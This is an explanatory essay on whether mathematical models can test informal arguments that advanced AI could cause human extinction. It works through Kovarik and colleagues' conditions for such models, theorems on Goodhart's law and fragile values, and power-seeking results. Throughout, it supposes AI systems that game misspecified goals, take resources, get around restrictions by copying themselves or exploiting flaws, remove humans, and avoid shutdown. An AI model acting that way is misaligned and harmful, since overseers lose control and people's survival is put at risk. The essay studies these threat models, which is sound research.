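# Can formal models test informal arguments about existential risk from AI?

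## What it means to test an argument with a model

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and they mostly argue for this in ordinary language. In a typical version, an AI system pursues a goal that its designers stated imperfectly, it takes over resources that people need to live, and nobody manages to stop it. This argument is informal because its key words ("goal", "resources", "stop") have no mathematical definition, so two careful readers can accept every sentence and still interpret the argument differently. A formal model is a mathematical description of a situation from which people can derive or compute results. Critics of the informal arguments often ask for such a model, and several researchers have tried to supply one. Whether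 a model's results count for or against the argument depends on what the model contains.

Models are needed because no experiment can safely settle whether AI will cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that people should not run the test unless they are already confident that AI will not cause extinction. Collecting less direct evidence has a milder version of the same problem, because it usually means building powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, had made the point about existential risks in general. Societies handle most dangers by watching what goes wrong, limiting the damage and improving their precautions, but this fails where there is "no opportunity to learn from failure". Experiments on existing AI systems can still provide evidence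 about single premises, such as whether systems exploit loopholes in their instructions.

Past events are not much help either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones and estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. They are sceptics criticising the use of probability forecasts in policy, but anyone who accepts their criticism has a reason to want a good model.

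Evolutionary biologists have long worked under similar limits, since nobody can easily rerun the origin of a species. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes how the field uses "proof-of-concept" models to test explanations that exist only in words. The modeller writes the assumptions down as mathematics, derives what follows, and compares this with what the verbal explanation predicted. For years, biologists assumed that animals which stay near their birthplace would evolve altruism towards their neighbours, because the neighbours are mostly relatives. A simple model by Taylor in 1992 showed that staying put is not enough, because competition between relatives exactly cancels the benefit of having them close by. The verbal argument had left out that competition, and few people had noticed.

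Such a model tests whether the premises lead to the conclusion. Servedio and colleagues leave it to observation to test whether the premises hold in nature.

### Arguments and propositions

Evaluating an argument can be far easier than evaluating the proposition it supports, because one need only consider what the argument relies on. For example, someone might argue that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. Evaluating whether the rocket will miss requires considering everything that could affect the flight, including the chemistry of the fuel and any satellites in the way, but evaluating this argument doesn't require those details. The task is particularly easy when a plan is so bad that many separate arguments against it would work, because one can pick the simplest.

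Showing that an argument fails does not settle whether its conclusion is true. The first American attempt to hit the Moon, in January 1962, illustrates this. If someone had predicted that the probe would miss because the Moon moves, the planners could have refuted that argument before launch, since they knew that the Moon moves. The probe still missed, for other reasons. According to NASA's *Ranger 3*, faulty transistors in the launcher's guidance system sent the probe off too fast, an incorrect course change followed, and the probe reached the Moon 14 hours early and missed it by 36,793 km.

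Servedio and colleagues describe an example from biology. Female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eyestalks. Researchers proposed that this preference evolved because long eyestalks indicate a Y chromosome that resists a "driving" X chromosome, one that is passed to more than half of a male's offspring. A model then showed that females with the preference would have lower fitness than females without it, so the preference would never evolve for that reason. Further modelling found that it could evolve if the relevant gene were instead on the X chromosome, close to the gene for eyestalk length, and later evidence supported that arrangement.

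Inferring that a conclusion is false because one argument for it is bad is a mistake that logicians call the argument from fallacy. A refutation should still make people less confident in the conclusion if they believed it because of that argument, but not if they believed it on other grounds. So two camps that disagree strongly about AI risk will probably still do so after a model has been used to refute one argument, even if both accept the result.

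### The rocket and the Moon

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an invented dispute. Alice has built a rocket that cannot steer after launch, and she is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob can think of many reasons why it will not, and he offers her an argument with three premises. They agree to settle the question with a model. A fully realistic one may need mathematics that neither of them understands, or even mathematics that nobody in their world has invented yet, such as calculus. They therefore look for a model that is wrong in many respects but still informative about Bob's argument, which means that it must meet a condition set by each of his premises.

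| Bob's premise | What a model needs in order to test it |
|---|---|
| At launch, the rocket points directly at the Moon. | A direction for the rocket and a direction for the Moon |
| The Moon will move away from where it was at launch. | A Moon whose position changes over time |
| The rocket is too slow to get there before this happens. | The time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position |

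A model must meet all of these conditions to be informative about this argument. For example, a diagram might show Earth at the bottom, a stationary Moon at the top and the rocket on the line between them. The diagram has directions, so it can represent the rocket's aim. But because the Moon doesn't move, the rocket hits it at any speed. Alice could not use that hit as evidence against Bob, because she would have assumed away the motion he was talking about.

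We can now have the Moon move sideways at a constant speed and give the rocket a speed as well. This model meets all three conditions, but it still fails as a test because it omits the Moon's size. That omission guarantees that Bob wins, just as keeping the Moon stationary guaranteed that Alice did. If the Moon is a point, any movement takes it out of the rocket's path. Even a rocket travelling at almost the speed of light would take 1.3 seconds to arrive, by which time the Moon would have moved 1.3 km. The model would count this as a miss, although the real Moon is nearly 3,500 km across.

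So the conditions can rule out a model but can't show that it is adequate. Kovarik and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the exercise at least makes missing features easier to notice. They also require, independently of Bob's premises, that the modeller has tried to match reality. For example, Alice cannot make up a speed for the Moon and report what follows from it.

NASA's *Compare Earth and the Moon* lists the Moon's average distance from Earth as 384,400 km, its mean orbital speed as 3,680.5 km/h (about 1.02 km/s) and its radius as 1,737.5 km. Suppose the rocket flies in a straight line at a steady 11 km/s, about the speed needed to escape Earth.

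- The trip takes 384,400 ÷ 11 ≈ 34,900 seconds, or about 9.7 hours.
- In that time the Moon moves 34,900 × 1.022 ≈ 35,700 km, roughly ten times its own diameter.

The rocket misses by a wide margin. To hit, it would have to arrive before the Moon had moved by more than its own radius, which takes 1,737.5 ÷ 1.022 ≈ 1,700 seconds, a little over 28 minutes. That requires a speed above 384,400 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 226 km/s, about twenty times the rocket's actual speed. The model therefore shows both that Bob's argument works against this rocket and that it would fail against one faster than 226 km/s.

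The model is crude. It is flat, its Moon travels in a straight line, and it has no gravity. It also starts the rocket at the centre of the Earth, because the distance it uses, 384,400 km, is measured from centre to centre, according to a table from the University of Northern Iowa. Starting from the surface lowers the required speed to about 222 km/s, but this difference is unimportant here.

Gravity is the omission that should worry Alice and Bob. The Artemis II mission, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, gives an idea of its effect. NDTV's *How Long Will It Take For The Artemis II Astronauts To Reach The Moon?* (2026) gives the spacecraft's speed after its departure burn as 24,500 miles per hour, almost exactly the 11 km/s of the example. The National Space Society's *Artemis II Mission Day 2 Recap April 2* reports that the burn took place at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time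 on 2 April. It also reports that the spacecraft had slowed to 4,100 miles per hour, or 1.8 km/s, by about 94,000 miles from Earth. NASA (2026) scheduled the closest approach to the Moon for 7 p.m. on 6 April. The trip thus took about 95 hours, compared with 9.7 in the flat model. In that time the Moon travels about 350,000 km.

The flat model gets the trip time wrong by a factor of ten, but it still tests Bob's argument because the error favours Alice. With gravity included, her rocket would arrive later and miss by more. At the speeds where she would win, gravity hardly matters, since Earth's pull would slow a rocket that left at 226 km/s by about 0.3 km/s. The Moon's gravity helps her by drawing the rocket in, but at 11 km/s it widens the target by only about 2 per cent.

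Servedio and colleagues distinguish critical assumptions from logistical ones. Critical assumptions are part of the hypothesis, so a model without them does not test it. Logistical assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, and the modeller should give readers some assurance that they do not qualitatively change the result. The Moon's motion is critical to Bob's argument, while the absence of gravity is a logistical assumption. The comparison with Artemis II provides the assurance for that assumption.

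### Straightforward evaluation

Alice and Bob carried out a straightforward evaluation, in which they modelled the dynamics that the argument describes, put in the data and looked at what followed. A dynamic is any process that an argument relies on, such as the Moon moving or, in the arguments about AI, a system taking resources for other uses. The necessary conditions apply to this kind of test, with two caveats.

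The conditions a model must meet depend on how someone phrases the argument. If Bob had said only that "the rocket will miss because the Moon moves", the only clear requirement would have been that the model's Moon can move. A model with a moving Moon and no travel time for the rocket would meet that requirement, but it fails the conditions set by his three-premise version. A critic and a defender of an argument about AI can therefore disagree over whether a model is relevant, and both can be right about the version they have in mind. The remedy is to write out the premises before choosing the model.

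There may also be cleverer ways to test an argument. If Alice launches the rocket and it lands, something in Bob's argument was wrong, even if no one can say what. Someone could also split the argument into independent parts and test each with a small model, even though none of these models meets all the conditions by itself. Both approaches are legitimate. A necessary condition rules out a model only for the straightforward evaluation of one particular argument, and a person who reworks the argument first may get further with the same model. When the risk is extinction, we can't run the experiment to see what happens, so splitting the argument is the more promising approach.

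The rocket example also favors modeling in one respect, because NASA publishes the three numbers about the Moon that it needs. Nobody publishes data on how quickly a future AI system could take over resources, or on how badly its designers will have stated its goal. Without such data, a model can still show whether the premises would lead to the conclusion if they were true, and for what range of values, as Taylor's model did for altruism. But it cannot show whether the real values fall within that range.

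### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) gives a more general account of what makes a model good enough. She argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is true, because they usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. On her stricter definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if and only if that purpose is very likely to be achieved in uses of that type. Her weaker definition requires only success on a single occasion, which could be luck.

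Her example of a plainly inadequate model is similar to the stationary Moon. Some climate models have a "slab ocean", which has no internal currents or mixing. An evaluator who learns this can reject such a model, without running it, for finding out how ocean dynamics will change as greenhouse gases accumulate. The slab may do no harm for other purposes. Climate scientists reason this way in practice. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (Parker, 2022) discusses how they gave less weight to some recent models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

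Parker notes that a modeller's purpose may be to predict an event correctly and for roughly the right reasons, taking account of the main factors that decide it. Bob's case requires both. A model in which the rocket explodes on the launch pad correctly predicts that it will not reach the Moon, but it is useless for testing whether the Moon's motion makes the rocket miss.

On this view, adequacy depends on more than the match between a model and its target. The user, the method, the circumstances and the goal all matter, and they matter jointly. Fidelity, meaning how closely a model matches the part of the world it stands for, is therefore no guarantee of fitness: a set of equations can be very accurate and so complex that its users cannot find the explanation in it. Parker describes a model of the Rhine delta whose makers needed it to run fast, because they had to compare many water policies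 within a five-year programme. A slower model might have been more faithful to the river and less useful to them. (The biologist Richard Levins had argued in 1966 that modellers must trade precision, generality and realism against one another.)

One objection is that this standard is too demanding, because evaluators who have to weigh the target, the user, the method and the circumstances together may never find out whether a model is adequate. Parker concedes that this happens, for instance with long-range climate predictions to within a stated margin of error, and recommends trying a related purpose that is easier to achieve, such as showing that an outcome is possible. This advice applies well to AI. A model that is useless for estimating the probability of extinction may be adequate for checking whether one premise follows from another, in which case the person who built it should claim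 only that it is adequate for that check.

Checking whether a model is adequate is hard for the same reason that experiments are. Scientists don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether their model of drifting radioactive material is adequate. They can test it on other materials in other places, but Parker warns that success over simple terrain gives only weak support if the land around the reactor is more complex. Someone who checks a model of AI against the behaviour of weaker systems has the same difficulty, and knows less about how those systems differ from stronger ones.

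The view has critics, though the most recent challenge is narrow. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy can be a poor standard when different people generate and use the data. The argument concerns models of data, not theoretical models like Bob's. But theorists face a version of the same problem when a researcher builds a model for one purpose and someone else cites it in support of a much broader claim.

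### Terms from the debate about AI

Four ideas recur in the informal arguments about AI and in the models that researchers have built of them.

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In AI, the target is a goal specification, meaning the statement, reward or training signal that specifies what a system should achieve. In a well-known example, an AI agent rewarded for points in the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to steer in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Kovarik and colleagues study Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction.

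Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, help with a wide range of final goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and a system built to make steel would both achieve more with more electricity, and neither could continue its work if someone switched it off. The claim covers only what would be useful to a system, so whether a real system would pursue those means is a separate question.

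An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. It prefers an even chance of 30 or nothing to a guaranteed 10, because the gamble's expected value is 15. The definition doesn't limit what the agent values.

A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of reaching each state after each action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Modellers usually make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent's total is

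R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the first state, s₁ the next, and so on. An agent that chooses its actions to make the average of this total as large as possible is an expected-utility maximiser, with total reward as its utility. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earns 1 at every step for ever collects 10 in all. If someone switches it off after the first step and it earns nothing more, it collects 1. For this reward function at least, the advantage of staying switched on is plain arithmetic.

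The builder of a Markov decision process lists every possible state and action in advance. Many such models have no state that could stand for human extinction, so they can't represent the conclusion of an argument that ends in extinction. The diagram with the stationary Moon has the same kind of limitation.

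## The argument that any goal pursued to the extreme ends in extinction

Kovarik and colleagues use the rocket to introduce their method. Their main subject is the argument that a sufficiently powerful AI system would cause human extinction, and they ask what a model would need to test it. They take no position on whether the argument succeeds. They consider only accidents, in which someone unintentionally builds or deploys an agent whose goals differ from what its designers meant. They exclude deliberate misuse, and also harm that arises from society as a whole, although they expect some of the same conditions to apply there.

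### The weak version of the law

The argument's conclusion is that almost every goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it far enough. This is the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that accompanies the paper, puts it more bluntly: "if you optimise an imperfectly aligned goal sufficiently hard, you die".

The version is weak because it concerns only extreme optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues assume an arbitrarily powerful optimiser and leave open whether anyone could build one. A person can therefore accept the weak version and still think that AI is safe, if they believe no real system will come near the dangerous level. A forecast that AI will kill everyone needs further premises about how capable the systems will become and what people will do about them.

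A quantitative version would supply part of what is missing, by stating how much optimisation a given goal can bear before the result is extinction. Between the two lies a uniform version, which differs from the weak one in the order of its quantifiers:

- **Weak:** for virtually every goal, there is some level of optimisation at which pursuing it causes extinction.
- **Uniform:** there is some level of optimisation at which pursuing virtually any goal causes extinction.

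Suppose a crude goal becomes fatal at level 10 and a careful one at level 1,000, and each further year of work on the specification multiplies the fatal level by ten. The weak version is true of all these goals, but designers who improve their specifications faster than their systems gain power never reach a fatal level. If the uniform version is true, that strategy stops working beyond some level.

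"Virtually any" allows exceptions. A trivial goal, such as shutting down immediately, gives an agent no use for extra power. A perfect specification of human values would also be safe, if anyone could write one. A rule of conduct counts as a goal too, provided that it ranks the agent's options so that some are best. Kovarik and colleagues deliberately keep the definition loose and leave a formal one to later work.

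### Four premises and what they require of a model

The argument has four premises, and Kovarik and colleagues attach a reason to each. They derive the necessary conditions from these reasons.

The first premise is that any realistic attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness", "human" and "being alive" rest on many layers of abstraction above physics and so are hard to define formally. For example, if an AI system is trained to maximise the number of smiling humans, microscopic pictures of smiling humans might satisfy its specification even better than real people do.

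A model can test this argument only if the things people care about are not among the model's basic building blocks. Kovarik and colleagues give the extreme case of a model whose agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". Its designer can specify human values perfectly by penalising "harm", so the difficulty of specifying them, which the argument assumes, cannot arise.

Developers can correct a system's goal repeatedly, as they do when they train it on human feedback. Kovarik and colleagues consider such methods promising but not a complete solution to this problem, because one can view the whole process as a goal itself. A system continually trained on human feedback is in effect maximising long-term human approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for what people value.

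According to the second premise, a misspecified goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its environment unless something constrains it. This applies the idea of instrumental convergence. Resources help with most goals, and almost anything can be modified or dismantled to get them. The microscopic pictures would be harmless in themselves, but making as many as possible might involve taking apart much of the Earth.

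The corresponding condition is that the model must let the agent modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment. Gather Town, a virtual space for online conferences, has many parts but fails this condition because they are inert. Many AI test environments fail for the same reason. A door in them may be open or closed, but it cannot be destroyed, because the designers had no need for that.

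The third premise is that such disruption, taken far enough, would kill everyone. People depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. They are also likely to object to large changes that they could survive, which might give the agent a reason to remove them first. The model therefore needs outcomes that represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a crash could be interpreted as the death of the boat's captain, but not as the extinction of humanity.

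The world also differs from most test environments in its starting state. People have arranged the world to suit themselves, so a large random change would almost certainly make it worse for them. In many AI benchmarks, a random state is about as good as the starting one.

The fourth premise concerns prevention. Designers could prevent harm by giving the agent exactly the right goal, which the first premise rules out, or by restricting what it can do. The premise is that restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers many ways around them. Kovarik and colleagues name four general sources of failure, and the argument needs only one of them. The model must accordingly have at least one of these features:

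- other agents or powerful processes, such as economic pressures, that respond flexibly to what the agent does
- the possibility for the agent to copy itself
- restrictions that exist entirely inside the environment
- dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about

The third feature is the least familiar. A bishop in chess cannot leave its diagonals, however well the player plays, because the restriction is a rule of the model. Restrictions on a real system consist of locks, software and people, which are parts of the world in which the system acts. A modeller who represents a restriction as an unbreakable rule has assumed that premise four is false, much as Alice assumed that premise two was false when she kept the Moon still.

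### Two general conditions

Kovarik and colleagues add two conditions that do not depend on this argument. The first is that the modeller designed or chose the environment mainly because it was a reasonably accurate model of the phenomenon. This condition concerns how the model came about, so an honest attempt at accuracy is enough. They imagine a world just like ours except that nobody can build advanced agentic AI. A modeller who used this world as the environment would fail the condition even if such AI later proved impossible, because nobody knows that now.

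Without this condition, anyone could build a model in which the law holds. For example, a modeller could represent every outcome as an infinite string of digits, pick one string at random to stand for utopia, and let all the others stand for extinction. Nobody can write down the good string in full, so almost every goal a designer could specify leads to extinction. The modeller's choices guarantee this result whether real AI is dangerous or harmless.

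The second general condition is that an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not, and even a simulation of it running on Newtonian physics would not. Failing this condition is less serious than failing the others, because researchers can still run experiments in an environment they cannot solve.

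The conditions overlap, but none is redundant. The image collection ImageNet meets the first condition, since its pictures consist of pixels and "dog" is not a primitive, but nothing in it can be dismantled. A simulation of a distant region of the universe that contains no people could meet every condition except the one about extinction.

### Seven environments

The table applies the conditions to seven environments. Kovarik and colleagues reach some of these verdicts themselves, and the others follow from their wording. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves, and Cart Pole is a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and conquest. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule, and some patterns can copy themselves.

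| Environment | Human concepts not primitive | Nearly everything modifiable | Extinction possible | Restrictions can fail | Built to model the risk accurately | Provable near-optimal strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gridworld | No | No | Only if a square stands for it | No | No | Yes |
| Cart Pole | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chess | No | No | No | Partly, since an opponent reacts | No | Doubtful |
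| Diplomacy | No | No | No | Yes, through other players | No | Doubtful |
| Minecraft | Partly | Largely | Only with a model of Earth built inside it | No | No | No |
| Game of Life | It has no human concepts | Yes | No | Yes, through copying | No | No |
| Perfect simulation of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gridworld fails the first condition because its designer and its agent use the same vocabulary. If people want the agent to keep off the lava, the designer can specify that exactly, because "lava square" is already an item in the model.

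Minecraft comes closer than the other games. Its world consists of blocks that a player can break up and reuse, and a house is just an arrangement of blocks that the player cares about. But resources matter less in Minecraft than in reality. An agent in the game whose goal is to sit still for as long as possible needs very little, whereas a real machine with that goal would need energy and spare parts. A modeller could reduce this difference by adding decay to the game.

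None of the seven examples passes every test. The two that experts can certainly solve fail nearly all the other tests, and no one can solve the simulation that passes the others. Seven examples cannot prove that nothing could pass every test, a conjecture that a later section discusses.

### Two readings of chess

Whether a model gets a "no" in the table depends on what it stands for. The rules of chess are an almost perfectly accurate model of two people playing chess, and under that reading nobody dies in any position. If chess is instead a metaphor for war between two medieval kingdoms, captured pieces stand for dead soldiers, but nobody designed the rules to match medieval warfare.

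Both readings are legitimate, but it is a mistake to use the first to show that the model is accurate and the second to show that it covers deaths, because neither reading shows both. Philosophers call this kind of move a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a bold claim by retreating to a modest one and then returns to the bold claim.

*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* guards against this with a semi-formal definition of the law. The modeller must first fix an interpretation φ, which maps each state of the model to a state of the real world.

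- A model state ω stands for extinction if everyone on Earth is dead in φ(ω).
- A goal leads to extinction at the extreme if there is some state ω₀ such that every state the goal ranks at least as high as ω₀ stands for extinction.
- The weak version holds, for that model under that interpretation, if virtually all goals are of this kind.

Chess fails under both readings, because even when the game is treated as a metaphor for war, both kings are always on the board and no position represents the death of everyone. In a gridworld where one square represents a button that kills humanity, a goal that rewards stepping on that square leads to extinction, but a goal that penalises it does not. The second goal is just as easy to write, so the weak version of the argument is false there too.

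None of this shows that a chess-playing AI system is safe. A real chess program runs on a computer connected to other things, and the model of chess does not include the computer. A sceptic who cited the harmlessness of chess as a game would make the same mistake as a proponent who cited the dead soldiers.

### Tests of single steps

If someone splits the argument into parts and tests each part with its own small model, a model can skip a condition if it assumes the corresponding premise. For example, a model that treats "crash" as a primitive can show what follows from a goal that is already wrong, but not that goals are hard to specify.

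The step from a wrong goal to a dangerous one needs testing, because many wrong goals seem harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. The system is misaligned on one common definition because its goal is undesirable, but this alone is no reason to expect a disaster. The paper also discusses a more worrying condition called "rapid swamping", in which the system could value some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity.

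El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when an imperfect measure becomes harmful. They look at the discrepancy between the true goal and the measure, and prove that the outcome depends critically on its tail, meaning how often extreme values occur. Suppose that a school admits pupils by a test score that is the sum of ability and luck. If extreme luck is far more common than extreme ability, the very highest scores belong mostly to lucky pupils, and raising the pass mark further stops selecting for ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is merely useless and a strong one when it is harmful. (Kovarik and colleagues use "weak" differently, for a claim about the extreme.)

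So an imperfectly specified goal is not enough to show that pursuing it to the extreme would be harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reply that nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy between the specified goal and the true one in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical statement of the true goal, which designers lack. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the specification leaves open. The theorems on tails do not establish this judgement about real systems.

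Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate a goal must be to rule out disaster. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number N of states. Humans give each state x a value f(x) between 0 and 1, the agent gives it a value g(x), and training guarantees only that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. They call g catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

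If humans do not value all states equally and consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic g can provably pass the training test exactly when β ≥ 1/N, so a single wrong state is enough. To see why, suppose the agent agrees with humans everywhere except on the worst state, which it values at 1. It values every other state at less than 1, so a strong enough optimiser ends up in the worst one.

One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans value the four settings of the switches at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (only one train turns), and 0 (both turn and collide). An agent that shares these values, except that it rates the collision at 1.0, is right about three of the four settings but causes a crash because it chooses the setting it rates highest.

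This theorem proves that such a case exists, whereas the law concerns virtually any goal. The difference is large in the railway example. Suppose one of the four settings is picked at random and given a random value between 0 and 1. The agent causes the crash only if the crash setting is picked (a 1 in 4 chance) and its new value exceeds 0.9 (1 in 10), a combined probability of 2.5 per cent. In 75 per cent of cases, the agent still sends both trains straight on.

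The result changes in a larger world. Ten switches, for example, have 1,024 settings. If the agent's values are random for 40 of them, and the best of the rest is worth 0.9, the chance that at least one error exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. The agent then almost always picks a setting it has misjudged, and the outcome depends on how many settings are disasters. Errors from real training are not random in this way, so these figures show only how much depends on the size of the world and the pattern of errors, neither of which the theorem specifies.

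### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a result that comes closer to covering "virtually any" goal. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises an imperfect version of its designer's reward function, where rewards depend only on outcomes. They place the threshold for catastrophe between two reference points. The first is the best outcome an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there. The second is the outcome when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something people could not use.

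They then prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes the agent's reward function must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here V is the threshold and ε is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. A small p increases the requirement because the agent probably can't reach any single safe outcome the designer describes, so the designer must describe many.

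The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits and the bound to about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes and which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities: describing a single outcome for an AI system that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions. For the bracket alone to reach one terabyte with V = 0.5, ε would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. The bound is therefore prohibitive if almost every arrangement of the world is worthless to people, which is close to the informal argument's original claim about human values.

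The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that grouping helps little when similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, because the factor 1/p then stays as large as before. The extended result still assumes that the values of different groups are independent.

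Of the listed conditions, this model leaves out restrictions that could fail and things that the agent dismantles. It assumes that human values are complex and derives that a safe goal is difficult to specify.

In the same work, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which bears on the quantitative version of the argument. Under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information can do better than the uninformed starting point if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. The law guarantees that a useful level of optimisation exists for some such goal, but it doesn't specify that level.

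### Objections to the conditions

These conditions, like those for the rocket, are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to one phrasing of the argument. Each condition comes from the reason given for a premise, so someone who holds the same premise for a different reason needs a different model.

Maier and colleagues' version of the argument includes a second source of imperfection. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies the objective its developers specified, because data, computing time and network size are all limited. The system would therefore fall short of the objective even if the specification were perfect. To test this, a model needs a training process that makes errors. A Markov decision process whose agent maximises its reward exactly does not meet this requirement, however complicated its reward function is. The model does not need an outcome in which everyone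 is dead, because the argument's conclusion is irreversible loss of control.

Kovarik and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They present their argument as representative of existing ones, without claiming that it is the best, and expect the conditions to apply to a range of alternatives. The comparison with Maier and colleagues partly supports this expectation. Both arguments depend on goals being hard to specify and on an agent being able to defeat controls, but Maier and colleagues' argument omits one of the conditions and adds a new one.

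Online readers questioned the paper's focus on literal extinction. One considered it an odd outcome to study because it depends on questions that are very hard to reason about, such as whether an alien civilisation would pay an AI system for copies of human minds. This reader proposed instead setting the threshold for catastrophe at a greater than 50% chance that AI kills more than a billion people.

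Kovarik called the objection fair but replied that the ideas do not depend on the choice, since the aim is to find out which properties a model needs, not whether the argument succeeds. He did not want to use the billion-deaths threshold because it would include accidents after which people remain in control of the future. He also thought "existential risk" was too broad, because it covers futures in which humanity survives and does great harm. The reader then tentatively suggested "full loss-of-control to AIs" instead.

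Another reader argued that the list of conditions should also include strategic incentives. An AI system that cares nothing for people might still spare them if it expected to meet another AI system that would reward it for doing so. A model without such incentives could not show whether disruption leads to extinction, just as a model with a stationary Moon could not test Bob's argument. The reader proposed redefining the target as an outcome in which people are powerless and their fate depends entirely on a system that does not care about them. This makes the extra condition unnecessary, because people have lost control whether or not the system spares them. The new target is close to the first reader's "full loss-of-control", but it gives up the main advantage of literal extinction, which is its less ambiguous meaning.

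A later proposal, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), defines catastrophe without any state that stands for extinction. It compares an agent's performance with two values. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose state is random at every step. The agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave people at 99.99, while an agent that leaves them at 10 has removed nine-tenths of the value they would have had without it.

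They use Minecraft to explain why a fall to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. The game has no state in which humanity is extinct, but a random arrangement of its blocks would contain none of the houses or farms that players had built. If a catastrophe is defined as a fall to that value, Minecraft could represent one without containing a model of the Earth. The definition would not help test the third premise as Kovarik and colleagues state it, because an agent can undo most of what people have built and leave them alive.

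## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

The second premise of the extinction argument relies on the claim of instrumental convergence. Several researchers have tried to formalise this claim, and most of their theorems build on a model from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues designed it to clarify a dispute between people who expected intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals and people who thought this fear came from attributing human instincts to machines. They assume no such instincts, and prove that in many environments with a shutdown state, most reward functions make it optimal for a sufficiently patient agent to avoid that state.

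### A robot with four places to end up

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues fix the environment but not the reward function, and ask what an optimal agent would do under many reward functions.

For example, suppose a robot stands at the entrance of a building. It can switch itself off for good or enter the hall. Once in the hall, it can stay there or move permanently to the kitchen or the workshop. It can never return to the entrance. The robot can therefore end up in one of four states (off, hall, kitchen or workshop).

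A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total. Let V\*(s, γ) be that total for an agent that starts in state s with discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

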